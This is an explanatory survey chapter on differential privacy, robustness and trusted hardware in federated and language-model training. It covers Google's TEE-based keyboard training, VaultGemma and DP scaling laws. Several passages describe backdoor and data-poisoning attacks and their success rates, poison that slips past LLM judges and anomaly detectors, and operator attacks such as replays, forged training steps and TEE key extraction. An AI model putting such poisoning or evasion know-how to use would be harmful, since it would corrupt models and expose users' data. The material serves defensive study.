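Group privacy gives central DP a provable limit on poisoning, as it does for single records. When the guarantee covers everything from one user, an attacker with one account counts as one change, however many poisoned examples that account contains. Xie and colleagues used this to certify individual predictions. They train many models with fresh noise and average the models' confidence in each label. Let s₁ be the average confidence in the top label and s₂ in the runner-up. The prediction cannot change as long as the number of malicious users is below

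$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{s_1(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{s_2(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}.$$

This combines group privacy with the test that Lecuyer and colleagues used for altered images.

In one experiment, 200 users trained a model to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with 20 of them taking part in each round. At ε ≈ 0.63, the model was 97% accurate, and the certificates covered up to about 4 malicious users, or 2% of the total. This is close to the formula's limit at these settings. With δ = 0.0029, even a model with complete confidence in the right label would have K ≈ 4.5. With 90% confidence in one digit and 10% in the other, K is 1.7, enough to cover one attacker.

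Stronger privacy improves the certificates only up to a point. Lowering ε reduces the effect of each attacker, but the extra noise also makes the model less confident, which brings s₁ and s₂ closer. The best ε was about 0.63 for the digits and 0.15 for distinguishing photographs of aeroplanes from photographs of birds. The certificates also covered fewer attackers when users' data differed more.

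These certificates have serious practical limits. Xie and colleagues averaged 1,000 models to estimate the confidences, which weakens the privacy guarantee, as it did for the earlier certificates. Adding up the models' ε values gives a total of 630, compared with 0.63 for a single model, though more careful accounting would give a lower total. The proof also assumes a trusted server that clips every update. The certified limit applies to the number of malicious accounts, so one attacker who can register five accounts exceeds it.

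### What noise does to robust averaging

If users don't trust the server, they can add noise to their updates themselves and let the server combine the noisy updates with a robust rule such as the median. In 2021, Guerraoui and colleagues showed that this works badly for large models. The standard proofs for robust rules require the spread of honest updates around the true gradient to be smaller than the gradient's length times a constant, which depends on the rule and the share of attackers. If the spread is larger, an attacker's update can pass for an honest one.

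Privacy noise breaks this condition because it is drawn separately for every weight. For a model with a million weights, batches of 100 examples per user, and ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for each step, each draw has a standard deviation of about 0.21G, where G is the maximum length of any example's gradient. Together, the million draws form a vector about 212G long, while the true gradient is at most G long. Averaging over 10,000 users would shrink the noise a hundredfold, but a rule like Krum, which selects a single update, loses that reduction.

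The proof holds again only if the batch size grows with the square root of the number of weights or the share of attackers shrinks accordingly. Guerraoui and colleagues concluded that guaranteeing both properties is impractical for large models.

That conclusion was too pessimistic, because the condition is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved a bound that does not depend on it. Suppose n users hold m records each, up to f of the users are malicious, and the model has d weights. Each honest user's messages protect that user's records with DP. Let G now measure how much honest users' gradients differ because their data differs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the training error is then at least

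$$\underbrace{\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 n m^2}}_{\text{privacy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 m^2}}_{\text{privacy and robustness together}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{f}{n}\,G^2}_{\text{robustness}}.$$

The privacy term is the error that noise would cause if every user were honest. It grows with the number of weights and falls as more users join or each user holds more records.

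The robustness term is the error that attackers would cause if nobody added noise. When honest users' data varies a lot, a malicious update can look like one from an honest user with unusual data. No rule can reliably separate the two, so this error remains no matter how long training lasts.

The joint term arises because the noise makes malicious updates harder to detect. It equals the privacy term multiplied by f/d, where f is the number of attackers and d is the number of weights in the model, so it is small when weights far outnumber attackers. For a small network with 431,080 weights and 10 attackers, it is about 0.002% of the privacy term. In nearly all deep learning, then, the joint term adds little to the separate terms for privacy and security. The total can still be large, because the privacy term also contains d.

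Achieving this bound requires the right robust rule. With the median, the joint term in Allouah and colleagues' guarantee is d times larger, which makes it f times the privacy term. Their own rule considers every group of n − f users and finds the direction in which each group's updates vary most. It then averages the updates of the group for which this variation is smallest. With 100 users, 10 of them attackers, it must check about 17 trillion groups, so the rule is useful mainly for the proof.

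They also point out that the conflict depends on the server not being trusted. If it is trusted and only the finished model has to be private, privacy and robustness help each other, as in the work on private estimators described earlier.

The bound concerns error on the training data, but developers care more about error on new data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) studied the gap between the two in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*. When some users are malicious, more noise widens the gap under weak privacy but narrows it under strong privacy.

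The turning point depends on membership inference. In this threat model, malicious users can see the honest users' messages. If they can tell whether a particular record is present, they can adapt their attack, so a single honest record can have a large effect on the final model. Enough noise stops them from telling, so here privacy directly weakens an attack on integrity. But a smaller gap does not guarantee a better model, because the same noise raises the error on the training data.

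### Noise that cancels out

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) offers a compromise between local DP and secure aggregation. In its algorithm, CafCor, each pair of users shares a secret random seed. One user adds noise generated from the seed and the other subtracts it, as in the example with Ann, Bo and Cy. The noise is moderate, so a robust rule can still detect some malicious updates. Each user also adds a little independent noise that does not cancel.

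The server looks for the direction in which the noisy updates vary most and gives less weight to the updates that contribute most to that variation. It repeats this and keeps the weighted average for which this maximum variation is smallest. Unlike the 2023 rule, this rule is fast enough to use.

Malicious users can still increase the error by leaving out their half of the shared noise, so that their partners' half remains in the sum. The error due to privacy therefore grows with f + 1, where f is the number of malicious users. With 100 users, 5 of them malicious, it is 6 times the error under central DP, ignoring constants, compared with 100 times under local DP.

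In tests with those numbers, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST, matching the accuracy of central DP with no attackers. Local DP reached only about 30%. When the malicious users also gave their seeds to the server, CafCor's accuracy on MNIST fell by 8 points.

The paper concludes that privacy and robustness "can coexist without sacrificing utility", but the privacy in these tests was very weak, with an ε for each user's whole dataset of 27.8 on MNIST and 39.6 on Fashion-MNIST. The tests show that cancelling noise is far better than independent noise at the same ε, but not that a useful model can have strong privacy for each user.

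### Proving that a hidden update is within bounds

Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, let a server reject some malicious updates while all updates stay hidden. A user can prove a statement about their update, such as that it is no longer than the agreed limit, without revealing anything else about it. The server then includes only updates with valid proofs in the sum.

Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh introduced in 2017, splits each user's data among several servers. No server can read the data unless they all collude, but together they can check that it is valid. EIFFeL uses one main server, and users hold pieces of one another's updates and help check them. RoFL and ACORN use secure aggregation with a single server and add proofs about the size of each update.

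Such proofs let the server enforce a length limit on updates it can't see. Under secure aggregation, the server can't clip individual updates, so users have to clip their own. This still protects an honest user's privacy, because the user's own device does the clipping and the server can still add noise to the sum. But it doesn't limit poisoning, because a malicious user won't clip. Requiring every user to prove that their update is within the length limit restores the limit on poisoning, and certificates like those of Xie and colleagues could then apply without the server seeing every update.

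The amount of computation depends on what users have to prove. Checking an update's length directly means squaring every number in it. That takes 431,080 squarings per user in each round for the small network in the CafCor tests, and would take a billion for a model the size of VaultGemma. Comparing users with one another is harder still. Allouah and colleagues note that cryptography handles sums efficiently but needs much more computation for medians and nearest neighbours. They call zero-knowledge proofs computationally intensive for the same task and designed CafCor to avoid them. Google has instead moved the computation into trusted hardware, which the next section describes.

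A length limit also leaves the attacker free to choose the direction of the update. In experiments by Naseri and colleagues, the server enforced the same kind of limit that a proof would. With one attacker per round, backdoors still worked 26% of the time on CIFAR-10, 43% on a set of tweets and 60% to 70% on the Reddit comments. When half of the users were malicious, the rate on CIFAR-10 was 68%.

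A tighter limit would weaken these attacks, as the change from 5 to 3 did for the handwritten digits, but at some point it would also shorten the honest updates that the model learns from. Proofs can cover other conditions, such as whether an update points in roughly the same direction as one the server computed from public data. That would stop cruder attacks but could reject honest users whose data is unlike the public data.

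## Running private training in trusted hardware

A differential privacy guarantee holds only if the developer ran the algorithm that the proof describes, and outsiders usually cannot check this. The audits described earlier can disprove a stated ε but cannot prove it. Developers also have a reason to cheat, because less noise makes a better model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of Apple's DP software that found one component running with DP switched off.

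A trusted execution environment (TEE) can supply the missing evidence. The processor encrypts the memory a program uses, so the machine's operator cannot read it. Through a process called remote attestation, the processor also issues a signed report of which program is running. The report contains a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. *SNPGuard* (2024) explains that on AMD's server chips, a separate secure processor signs the report with a key derived from secrets in that chip's fuses. Anyone can check the signature and compare the hash with that of a published program.

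The finished model still leaves the TEE, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that this model can reveal its training data like any other. The program inside the TEE therefore has to train with DP.

### Google's system for keyboard models

Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe a system that Google now uses to train language models for its Android keyboard, Gboard. In the older system, each phone computed an update on its own data, and secure aggregation hid the individual updates from the server. A skilled user could inspect the software on the phone but not what the server did with the result. In the new system, phones upload the training data itself in encrypted form, and the server does all the training inside TEEs on AMD and Intel chips. It works as follows:

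1. Google publishes an access policy in a public log. The policy contains the full text of the training program and hashes of the software that will run it.
2. A phone fetches an encryption key from a key service, which also runs in TEEs. The phone checks that the log contains both the policy and the key service's software.
3. The phone encrypts its data, ties it to the policy and uploads it.
4. A TEE that is ready to train asks the key service for the decryption key. The key service releases it only if the attestation report matches the policy.
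5. The program trains with DP-FTRL, the correlated-noise method, and releases only noised versions of the model.

Because every phone checks the same log, Google can't show auditors one program and give some phones a policy for a different one. But attestation proves only that a particular program ran. Someone still has to read the program and confirm that it limits each device's influence and adds the right noise.

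### Releasing each round only once

Long training runs sometimes crash, so the program regularly saves its progress in encrypted form. A dishonest operator could use these saves to reduce the noise. After receiving the noised result of a round, the operator could deliberately crash the machine and restore an earlier save, and the program would run the round again with fresh noise. Averaging the results of 100 such runs could cut the noise to a tenth, although the privacy proof covers only one release.

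Reusing the same noise would be worse, as Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) show in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*. The operator could run a round with the target's data and some fake users who contribute zeros, then rerun it with only the fake users. Subtracting one result from the other would cancel the noise and leave the target's exact contribution.

In Google's system, the key service keeps a record of the latest release, and a TEE can release a result only by updating that record in the same step. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that saves its progress after every round and releases a model every 10 rounds. If the program crashes in round 206, a new TEE may resume from the save made after any round from 200 to 205, because nothing has left the TEE since round 200. It may not resume from round 199, because it would then release a model for round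 200 a second time.

The operator cannot erase the record without also losing the decryption keys. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same design, describes how the key service holds both in the memory of several TEEs, so restarting them all would clear both. The drawback is that if all these machines failed, the uploads would be permanently unreadable.

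Takagi and Hasegawa propose that users' devices protect the record instead. In each round, the TEE picks random devices as auditors. An auditor checks the attestation report and signs only if it has not already signed for the same saved state. The TEE continues once enough auditors, always more than half, have signed. Two conflicting versions of a round would therefore need some auditors to sign twice, which honest auditors do not do.

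They calculate that with 10 million users, of whom a tenth are malicious and a tenth drop out, 129 auditors per round would keep the chance of a successful attack over 10,000 rounds to at most one in 100 million. For each audit, a user downloads about 5 kilobytes and sends back 64 bytes, and the average user would do 0.13 audits in the whole run. Training can also recover from a crash that wipes the server's memory. However, the calculation depends on a trusted list of users, so an operator who could fill that list with fake accounts would defeat the audits.

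### More devices, less privacy loss

Google compared the two systems on a Japanese and an English language model. The table gives privacy loss as zCDP, a single number for the whole training run, where lower means more private.

| Measure | Older system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese model: contributions used | 8.5 million devices | 17.8 million uploads |
| English model: noise multiplier needed for zCDP 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |
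| English model: most rounds any device joined (of 5,000) | 8 | 3 |
| English model in live test: zCDP | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| English model in live test: training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

Each arm of the live test had 3.5 million devices. The best model from the new system had about a third of the privacy loss of the model already in use, with no meaningful change in typing speed or in how often people corrected the keyboard's suggestions. On the bell-curve scale described earlier, μ fell from about 1.13 to 0.66. An attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members could then correctly flag at most 4.7% of members, down from 11.6%.

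Most of this improvement comes from better scheduling. In the older system, a phone could contribute only while it was charging, on Wi-Fi and selected by the server. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available during the Japanese run, 20.5 million never received a task and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. Phones that were frequently available took part repeatedly, which used more of the privacy budget. The new system collected its 17.8 million uploads in about six days, before training began. Because the program has all the data from the start, it can use every upload a similar number of times and space those uses as far apart as possible, so it needs less noise.

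The operator can still see which encrypted uploads each round uses, so the privacy calculation gets no benefit from random sampling, which provided most of VaultGemma's protection. Daly and colleagues suggest shuffling the uploads verifiably, or fetching more than the program needs so that the operator doesn't know which ones it used.

So far Google has trained models of up to 10 million parameters this way, a hundredth the size of VaultGemma. Larger models may need GPUs, the chips used for most AI training, and only recent GPUs work well inside a TEE.

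### Checking work done on older GPUs

Ge and colleagues propose a way to verify DP training on GPUs that have no TEE. In their tests, training language models entirely inside a CPU's TEE took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as training on a GPU. Zero-knowledge proofs can be more than 1,000 times slower, even for a model with 10 million parameters.

This design divides training between a GPU and a trusted execution environment (TEE). The GPU computes each example's gradient, clips it and sends the average to the TEE. The TEE keeps the official copy of the model, adds the noise and updates the weights. It rejects any average longer than the clipping length C, since an average of clipped gradients can never exceed C. It also recomputes randomly chosen averages from the same batches, checking each with a probability of 10% in the main tests. The TEE keeps the noise and the decision to check hidden until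 the GPU has committed to its average.

An operator who cheats in one step has a 10% chance of being caught, which rises to 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, for one who cheats in 50 steps. The checks have to allow for small rounding differences between the two kinds of chip, and an operator could hide small changes within that allowance. The TEE therefore adds up the differences it finds and stops the run if the total grows too large. For GPT-2 models, an operator who hides changes totalling more than 9.5 clipping lengths has at most a 5% chance of passing.

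In an unchecked step, the operator can send any average up to length C. The most effective use of this is to train a second model without DP and push the official one towards it. With up to 50 forged steps at ε = 2, this improved results by less than one point on every task except one using shopping records, where accuracy rose by about 2.3 points. The gain is larger when privacy is weaker. At ε = 8, 120 forged steps raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 72.2% to as much as 85.4%.

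The operator could also use forged steps to leak data. In a batch of B examples, one honest record can move the average by at most C/B, and the noise is scaled to hide a change of that size. A forged average can move by up to 2C, or 2B times as far, because the operator could point it one way if a certain person is in the dataset and the opposite way if not. The noise would barely hide the difference. If M of T steps are forged and the dataset has N records, the worst-case privacy loss ε′ is approximately

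$$\varepsilon' \approx \varepsilon\sqrt{1 + \frac{M}{T}\,(4N^2 - 1)}.$$

With 50,000 records, forging 1% of the training steps multiplies ε by about 10,000, which leaves no meaningful privacy guarantee. Forging even one step in 5,000 multiplies ε by about 1,400.

The measured leakage was far smaller. The researchers ran membership inference on CIFAR-10 models trained at ε = 2, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The attack identified 0.09% of members after honest training and between 0.08% and 0.14% after training with 40 to 60 forged steps, all close to chance. However, the test was weak, because the attack identified only 1.14% of members even without DP. The forged steps were also meant to improve the model rather than to expose anyone's data.

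Ge and colleagues argue that a company has little reason to forge training steps to leak data. That is plausible, because the GPU already holds the training data in readable form, so a company that wanted to leak it could do so directly. Their method is useful for showing a regulator that a company added enough noise, and it increases training time by 4.4% to 14.9% on the language tasks. Unlike Google's system, it does not hide the data from the company.

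### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation reports can be trusted only if the keys that sign them stay secret. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts these keys from fully updated Intel and AMD servers. The attack uses equipment that sits between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that this equipment costs under $1,000. SC Media explains that the attack exploits deterministic encryption, which always turns the same value at the same memory address into the same encrypted text, so repeated patterns reveal information about what the program is doing.

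An operator with a stolen key could run any program on an unprotected machine and sign a report naming the approved program. In a system like Google's, the key service would then release the decryption keys.

TEE.fail requires physical access to the server. Here the operator owns the building, and users are not supposed to have to trust the operator, so this requirement doesn't reassure them as it would a company renting a machine in someone else's guarded data centre. *SNPGuard* describes AMD's technology as protecting against attackers with physical access, but AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that physical attacks are out of scope and that AMD plans no fix.

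Some attacks need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the root secret behind the attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan server chips. *SEV-Step* (2023) shows that an operator can pause a protected AMD machine after every instruction, which makes it much easier to infer secrets from side channels such as timing and memory use.

DP does not cover side channels, because it adds noise to the model and not to the program's behaviour. If the program takes longer to process long messages, for example, its running time reveals something about their length. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not yet prevent leaks through timing, memory access or the size of encrypted files. They also assume that the chip maker is independent of the operator. A chip maker that cooperated with the operator could certify a fake TEE, and users could not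 tell.

The new system therefore gives outsiders much better evidence about what the server does, but a hardware failure would also expose more. The old server received only updates, and secure aggregation combined them before the server could read them. The new one stores people's encrypted training data, which is only as safe as the TEEs that control the keys. Google limits the damage by making the keys expire, but it cannot guarantee the expiry because a TEE has no trusted clock of its own.

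### Filtering data that nobody may read

Even perfect hardware would not stop poisoning. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) notes that a TEE attests to a computation, not to the validity of its input. The operator can't read the uploads to check for poison, and may even be the attacker. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues say their key service does not stop anyone from adding fake uploads.

DP still protects real users' privacy when some users are fake, but it protects the model against only a few fake users. Suppose a backdoor has a 1-in-10,000 chance of appearing by accident in the English keyboard model. At zCDP 0.215, two malicious devices could raise that chance to at most 0.8%, and five could raise it to at most 33%. With ten, the guarantee sets no useful limit.

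The training program can read the data, however, so it could filter out poison inside the TEE. Filters that check each upload separately against a fixed rule are the easiest to add, and they don't weaken the privacy guarantee, because one person's data cannot affect what happens to anyone else's. The computing power is also available. In Google's analytics system, a four-billion-parameter language model already runs inside a TEE and sorts each upload by topic.

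How much such filters would catch depends on the poison. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), an off-the-shelf quality classifier flagged every poisoned text, but the poison was not designed to look natural. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested poison that resembled ordinary questions and answers. Three anomaly detectors and a language model used as a judge missed most of it, and in most configurations they found none.

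Publishing the program also lets attackers practise against any filter it contains. Google's design lets the operator avoid this by loading the filter as a secret routine while the program runs, as long as the program applies it to each user's data separately. But auditors could not then see which users' data the filter discards, and a dishonest operator could use it to bias the model.

Filters that compare uploads with one another can detect more, but they can also leak data. Krum, the rule that picks the update closest to its neighbours, outputs one user's update unchanged. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) shows how an operator could exploit this in a TEE that allows replays. The operator runs Krum repeatedly, leaving out a different encrypted update each time. When the output changes, the missing update is the one Krum had picked. The operator then removes that update permanently and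 repeats the process to expose others. Adding noise and releasing each round only once would block this attack.

A cutoff calculated from everyone's data can also leak information about one person. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues give an example from their analytics system, where each person contributes to one or two categories and the program sets a limit at the 83rd percentile. An operator could mix Alice's upload with 82 fake users who contribute to one category and 17 who contribute to two. The limit would then equal the number of categories Alice contributes to, revealing it to the operator. Google's solution is to calculate the limit with DP on a separate random sample of uploads. A filter that removed the most unusual 1% of uploads would need similar protection.

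The operator can also influence training by withholding honest uploads, which raises the share of malicious uploads among those that remain. In *DIST-FL*, several TEEs in different data centres keep a shared record of what they have received, so no single server can drop users without being noticed. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this with 50 machines and up to 3,400 users.

Some systems check data or training steps inside TEEs, mostly for organisations that have agreed to work together. *ExclaveFL* (2024) proves that each organisation cleaned its data with the agreed program, and adds less than 12% to the training time. Intel's OpenFL, which Daly and colleagues cite, runs TEEs on the contributors' own machines so the server can check which code produced an update. Both stop contributors from tampering with the process, but a contributor can still feed poisoned data into the correct program.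 *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024) says that TEEs can check whether datasets are trustworthy without revealing them, and cites earlier work for the method.

*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* does the most to check the data itself, using zero-knowledge proofs instead of a TEE. A water plant proves that its sensor readings are consistent with the plant's physics without revealing the readings. Text typed on a phone has no comparable physical laws to check it against, and neither of Google's two papers describes a filter for poisoned uploads.

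## What private training costs in accuracy, compute and reliability

Trusted hardware can show that a developer trained with clipping and noise, but it doesn't reduce the drawbacks of either. Clipping biases what the model learns, noise makes it less precise, and developers need more data and computation to reduce the noise's effect.

Suppose that, for one weight, nine examples in a batch of ten have a gradient of 1 and the tenth has a gradient of −12. The average is −0.3. With a clipping length of 1, the tenth gradient shrinks to −1 and the average becomes 0.8, so the weight moves in the opposite direction. A larger batch with the same mix of examples would have the same bias. A longer clipping length would reduce the bias, but the noise grows in proportion to the clipping length. Developers therefore tend to choose a short one. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*,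 McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose settings that clipped most gradients.

Noise favours no direction, so a larger batch does dilute it. McKenna and colleagues measure what is left with the noise-batch ratio, which is the noise multiplier divided by the batch size:

$$\bar\sigma = \frac{\sigma}{B}.$$

VaultGemma's noise-batch ratio is the 1.2 millionths calculated earlier. This ratio is a better guide to how well a model learns than the noise multiplier σ, which largely determines how private the model is.

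Lowering the ratio of noise to batch size by using larger batches takes more computation. Training a model with M weights for T steps, on batches of B sequences with S tokens each, takes about 6 × M × B × S × T arithmetic operations, so doubling the batch size doubles the computation. Clipping every example separately adds little to this if the software is efficient. VaultGemma's developers cut sequences to 1,024 tokens to allow larger batches, so the model learned only from short passages. According to Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, noise also makes training less stable, with a greater risk that the loss suddenly jumps or never converges.

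### Scaling laws for private language models

A scaling law predicts how good a model will be from its size and the resources used to train it. To find one for private training, McKenna and colleagues trained versions of BERT, with 4.5 million to 778 million weights, to fill in hidden words in text. They did this at 18 noise-batch ratios and without noise, then fitted a function that predicts the loss from the model's size, the number of steps and the ratio. Privacy accounting gives the ratio for any ε, dataset and batch size, so they could compare thousands of ways to allocate a compute budget without training a model for each.

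Private models should be much smaller than ordinary ones trained with the same computation. With 10²² operations and data from 100 million people, the best private model has about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion for the best model trained without privacy. The private model instead processes far more text. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per weight, but for private training at ε between 1 and 10, the best ratio is typically between 1,000 and 100,000.

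VaultGemma is in that range. Over 100,000 steps, it processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per weight. Under the ordinary rule, the same computation would train a model with about 50 billion weights. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because developers of ordinary models often train small ones for longer than the rule suggests so that they are cheaper to run.

Developers can partly trade privacy, data and computation against one another. The table gives some of McKenna and colleagues' estimates of the lowest loss a developer can reach and the amount of computation beyond which adding more brings little or no improvement.

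| People in the data | ε | Lowest loss | Operations needed | Best model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 | 6.65 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 4.6 million |
| 10 million | 4 | 2.81 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 49 million |
| 10 million | 64 | 1.66 | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million |
| 100 million | 1 | 2.26 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 130 million |
| 100 million | 4 | 1.66 | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million |
| 1 billion | 4 | 1.23 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 330 million |

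With data from 10 million people and ε = 4, the lowest loss a developer can reach is 2.81, which means giving the hidden token a probability of about 6%. Buying more chips won't lower the loss much. To reach a loss of 1.66, or a probability of about 19%, the developer could raise ε to 64, which gives up any useful privacy guarantee, or keep ε at 4 and collect data from ten times as many people. Either option takes over 100 times as much computation.

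Training on data from more people reduces the noise needed for the same ε, because each person is less likely to be in any given batch. This favours companies with huge user bases. A hospital group with 100,000 patients has almost no chance of training a useful language model from scratch at ε = 4, since a loss of 6.65 means the model gives the right token a probability of about 0.1%.

Data, computation and the privacy budget ε have to grow together. With a small dataset, larger batches soon stop helping because each person's data is used more often, which requires more noise. With little computation, more data or a looser ε soon stops helping. McKenna and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that larger batches bring diminishing returns above roughly N√(ε/T), where N is the number of records and T is the number of training steps. For VaultGemma this is about 57 million sequences, a hundred times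 its actual batch size. The rule ignores constants, but it suggests that computation limited VaultGemma more than its strict ε did, and that a looser guarantee would have improved the model only modestly.

Part of the reported penalty for privacy comes from poor settings. With computation fixed at 10¹⁹ operations, McKenna and colleagues compared the best configuration at each ε with three plausible fixed configurations. The one close to the ordinary scaling law, a large BERT with batches of 1,295, did very badly at most values of ε. Well-chosen settings matched the best of the three with a fifth of the computation. Weakening the privacy guarantee does not quickly restore the behavior of ordinary training. At ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection against membership inference, the best number of tokens per weight still behaved more like it does at ε = 1 than without privacy.

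These estimates come from one family of models with at most 778 million weights, so they may understate what larger models could gain from a billion people's data. The experiments also used actual batches of 1,024, on the assumption that only the noise-batch ratio matters. When McKenna and colleagues tested that assumption, smaller batches gave a lower loss at the same ratio if the noise was strong, and they could not fully explain why. But when VaultGemma's developers adapted the method to plan their run, its prediction was within 1% of the final loss.

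### VaultGemma's scores

*VaultGemma* compares its model with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| ARC-E (easy school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | not given |
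| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

VaultGemma's developers estimate that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. That is fair on average, but the gap varies by task. VaultGemma beats GPT-2 at trivia but scores nearly nine points lower on HellaSwag. Random guessing among HellaSwag's four possible endings would score 25%. VaultGemma scores 14 points above that, and Gemma 3 scores 36 points above it.

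Privacy explains only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the data and training methods of the older Gemma 2, and both changed in Gemma 3. The gap between VaultGemma and the strongest non-private models is far wider than the gap in the table, because Gemma 3 1B is very small by current standards.

No open model larger than VaultGemma and trained from scratch with DP appears to have come out since September 2025. In a June 2026 conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha still used VaultGemma as the example of DP at production scale.

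### What the minimum noise rules out

Ertan and van Dijk proved that some attacker can always do well when the noise multiplier is below the minimum described earlier. They also measured how this minimum affects accuracy. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results after 25 passes over shuffled data.

| Batch size | Minimum noise multiplier | Accuracy without DP | Accuracy with DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
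| 512 | 0.33 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 54.5% | 48.3% |

With batches of 128, the minimum noise cuts the model's accuracy by almost half but still leaves ε at 219 or more, far too high for a useful privacy guarantee. On a text classification task, the accuracy of a model with 136 million weights fell less, from 91.4% to 82.6%. Ertan and van Dijk conclude that DP-SGD cannot combine strong privacy with high utility under the standard worst-case assumptions.

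The theorem is narrower than that conclusion because it concerns the noise multiplier, while accuracy depends more on the noise-batch ratio. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 4,096 raises the minimum multiplier by half but cuts the ratio to a twentieth of its value, and the accuracy gap shrinks from 39 points to 6. The non-private model also did badly with the largest batches, probably because 25 passes through the data amounted to only about 300 updates. The experiments used settings tuned for ordinary training because they were meant to illustrate the minimum multiplier, not to reach the best accuracy.

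A developer with much more data can use large batches and still make many updates. VaultGemma was trained with about 24,500 updates per pass over its data, which puts its minimum noise multiplier at 0.22. Its actual multiplier was nearly three times that, but the noise in each update was still tiny because the batches were so large.

The result means that no method of privacy accounting can give a strong worst-case guarantee with less noise than the minimum. An accurate private model may still be possible with more noise. Weaker guarantees may also be possible, such as privacy that holds for typical datasets instead of every possible one, which Ertan and van Dijk suggest exploring.

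In a follow-up, *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, van Dijk and Ertan (2026) calculate how much noise is enough when each record goes into one randomly chosen batch per pass. With a noise multiplier of 1 and one pass of 1.14 million steps over 11.4 million records, an attacker's true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most one percentage point. That is excellent privacy, but the batches would average ten records. For a model with a million weights, the noise vector would be about 100 times the clipping length, and the model would learn almost nothing.

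However, the formula overstates the leakage about twentyfold at this noise level, according to the paper's own numerical check. Leakage is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so about 2,700 steps would probably give the same protection. Batches could then hold about 4,200 records, and the noise vector would shrink to about a quarter of the clipping length.

### More false statements

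Average test scores can hide what a private model does when it has not learned something. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested whether private models make more false claims. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion weights and a known data cutoff, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI and 231 about science that were newer than the cutoff. They then asked the model to write each article from its title, and used another language model to split the output into single claims and check them against the real article.

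They also ran the test on VaultGemma and non-private models without fine-tuning them. The table gives the average share of claims that passed the check.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| GPT-J fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-J fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| GPT-J fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| VaultGemma (pretrained at ε = 2) | 43.2% | 39.5% |
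| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 27.7% | 39.1% |

Private fine-tuning produced more false claims than ordinary fine-tuning, though the difference at ε = 16 on the AI articles could be due to chance. In most cases, the privately fine-tuned models were about as truthful as the original GPT-J or slightly more so. DP mainly reduced the benefit of training on the new articles. On the science articles, ordinary fine-tuning gained 4 points and private fine-tuning about 1.5. Private fine-tuning caused no significant loss of facts that GPT-J had learned in pretraining.

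The results for VaultGemma are worse. It was about as accurate as GPT-2 on the science articles, even though its pretraining data probably contained them and GPT-2's could not have. Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data as VaultGemma but has about twice as many weights, scored 50.3%.

The automatic checker is imperfect, so five computer science students also judged claims from 30 of the AI topics. Where both versions of GPT-J wrote fairly accurate articles, the source supported 54% of the claims from the ordinary version and 32% from the version with ε = 16. The students' average truth rating fell less, from 0.51 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1.

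A developer could easily miss the drop in accuracy because the private model often had better perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's fit to text, on the same science topics where its claims were less accurate. The private models also tended to repeat the same false claims from one attempt to the next, so a user who checks an answer by asking again may mistake a consistent error for knowledge.

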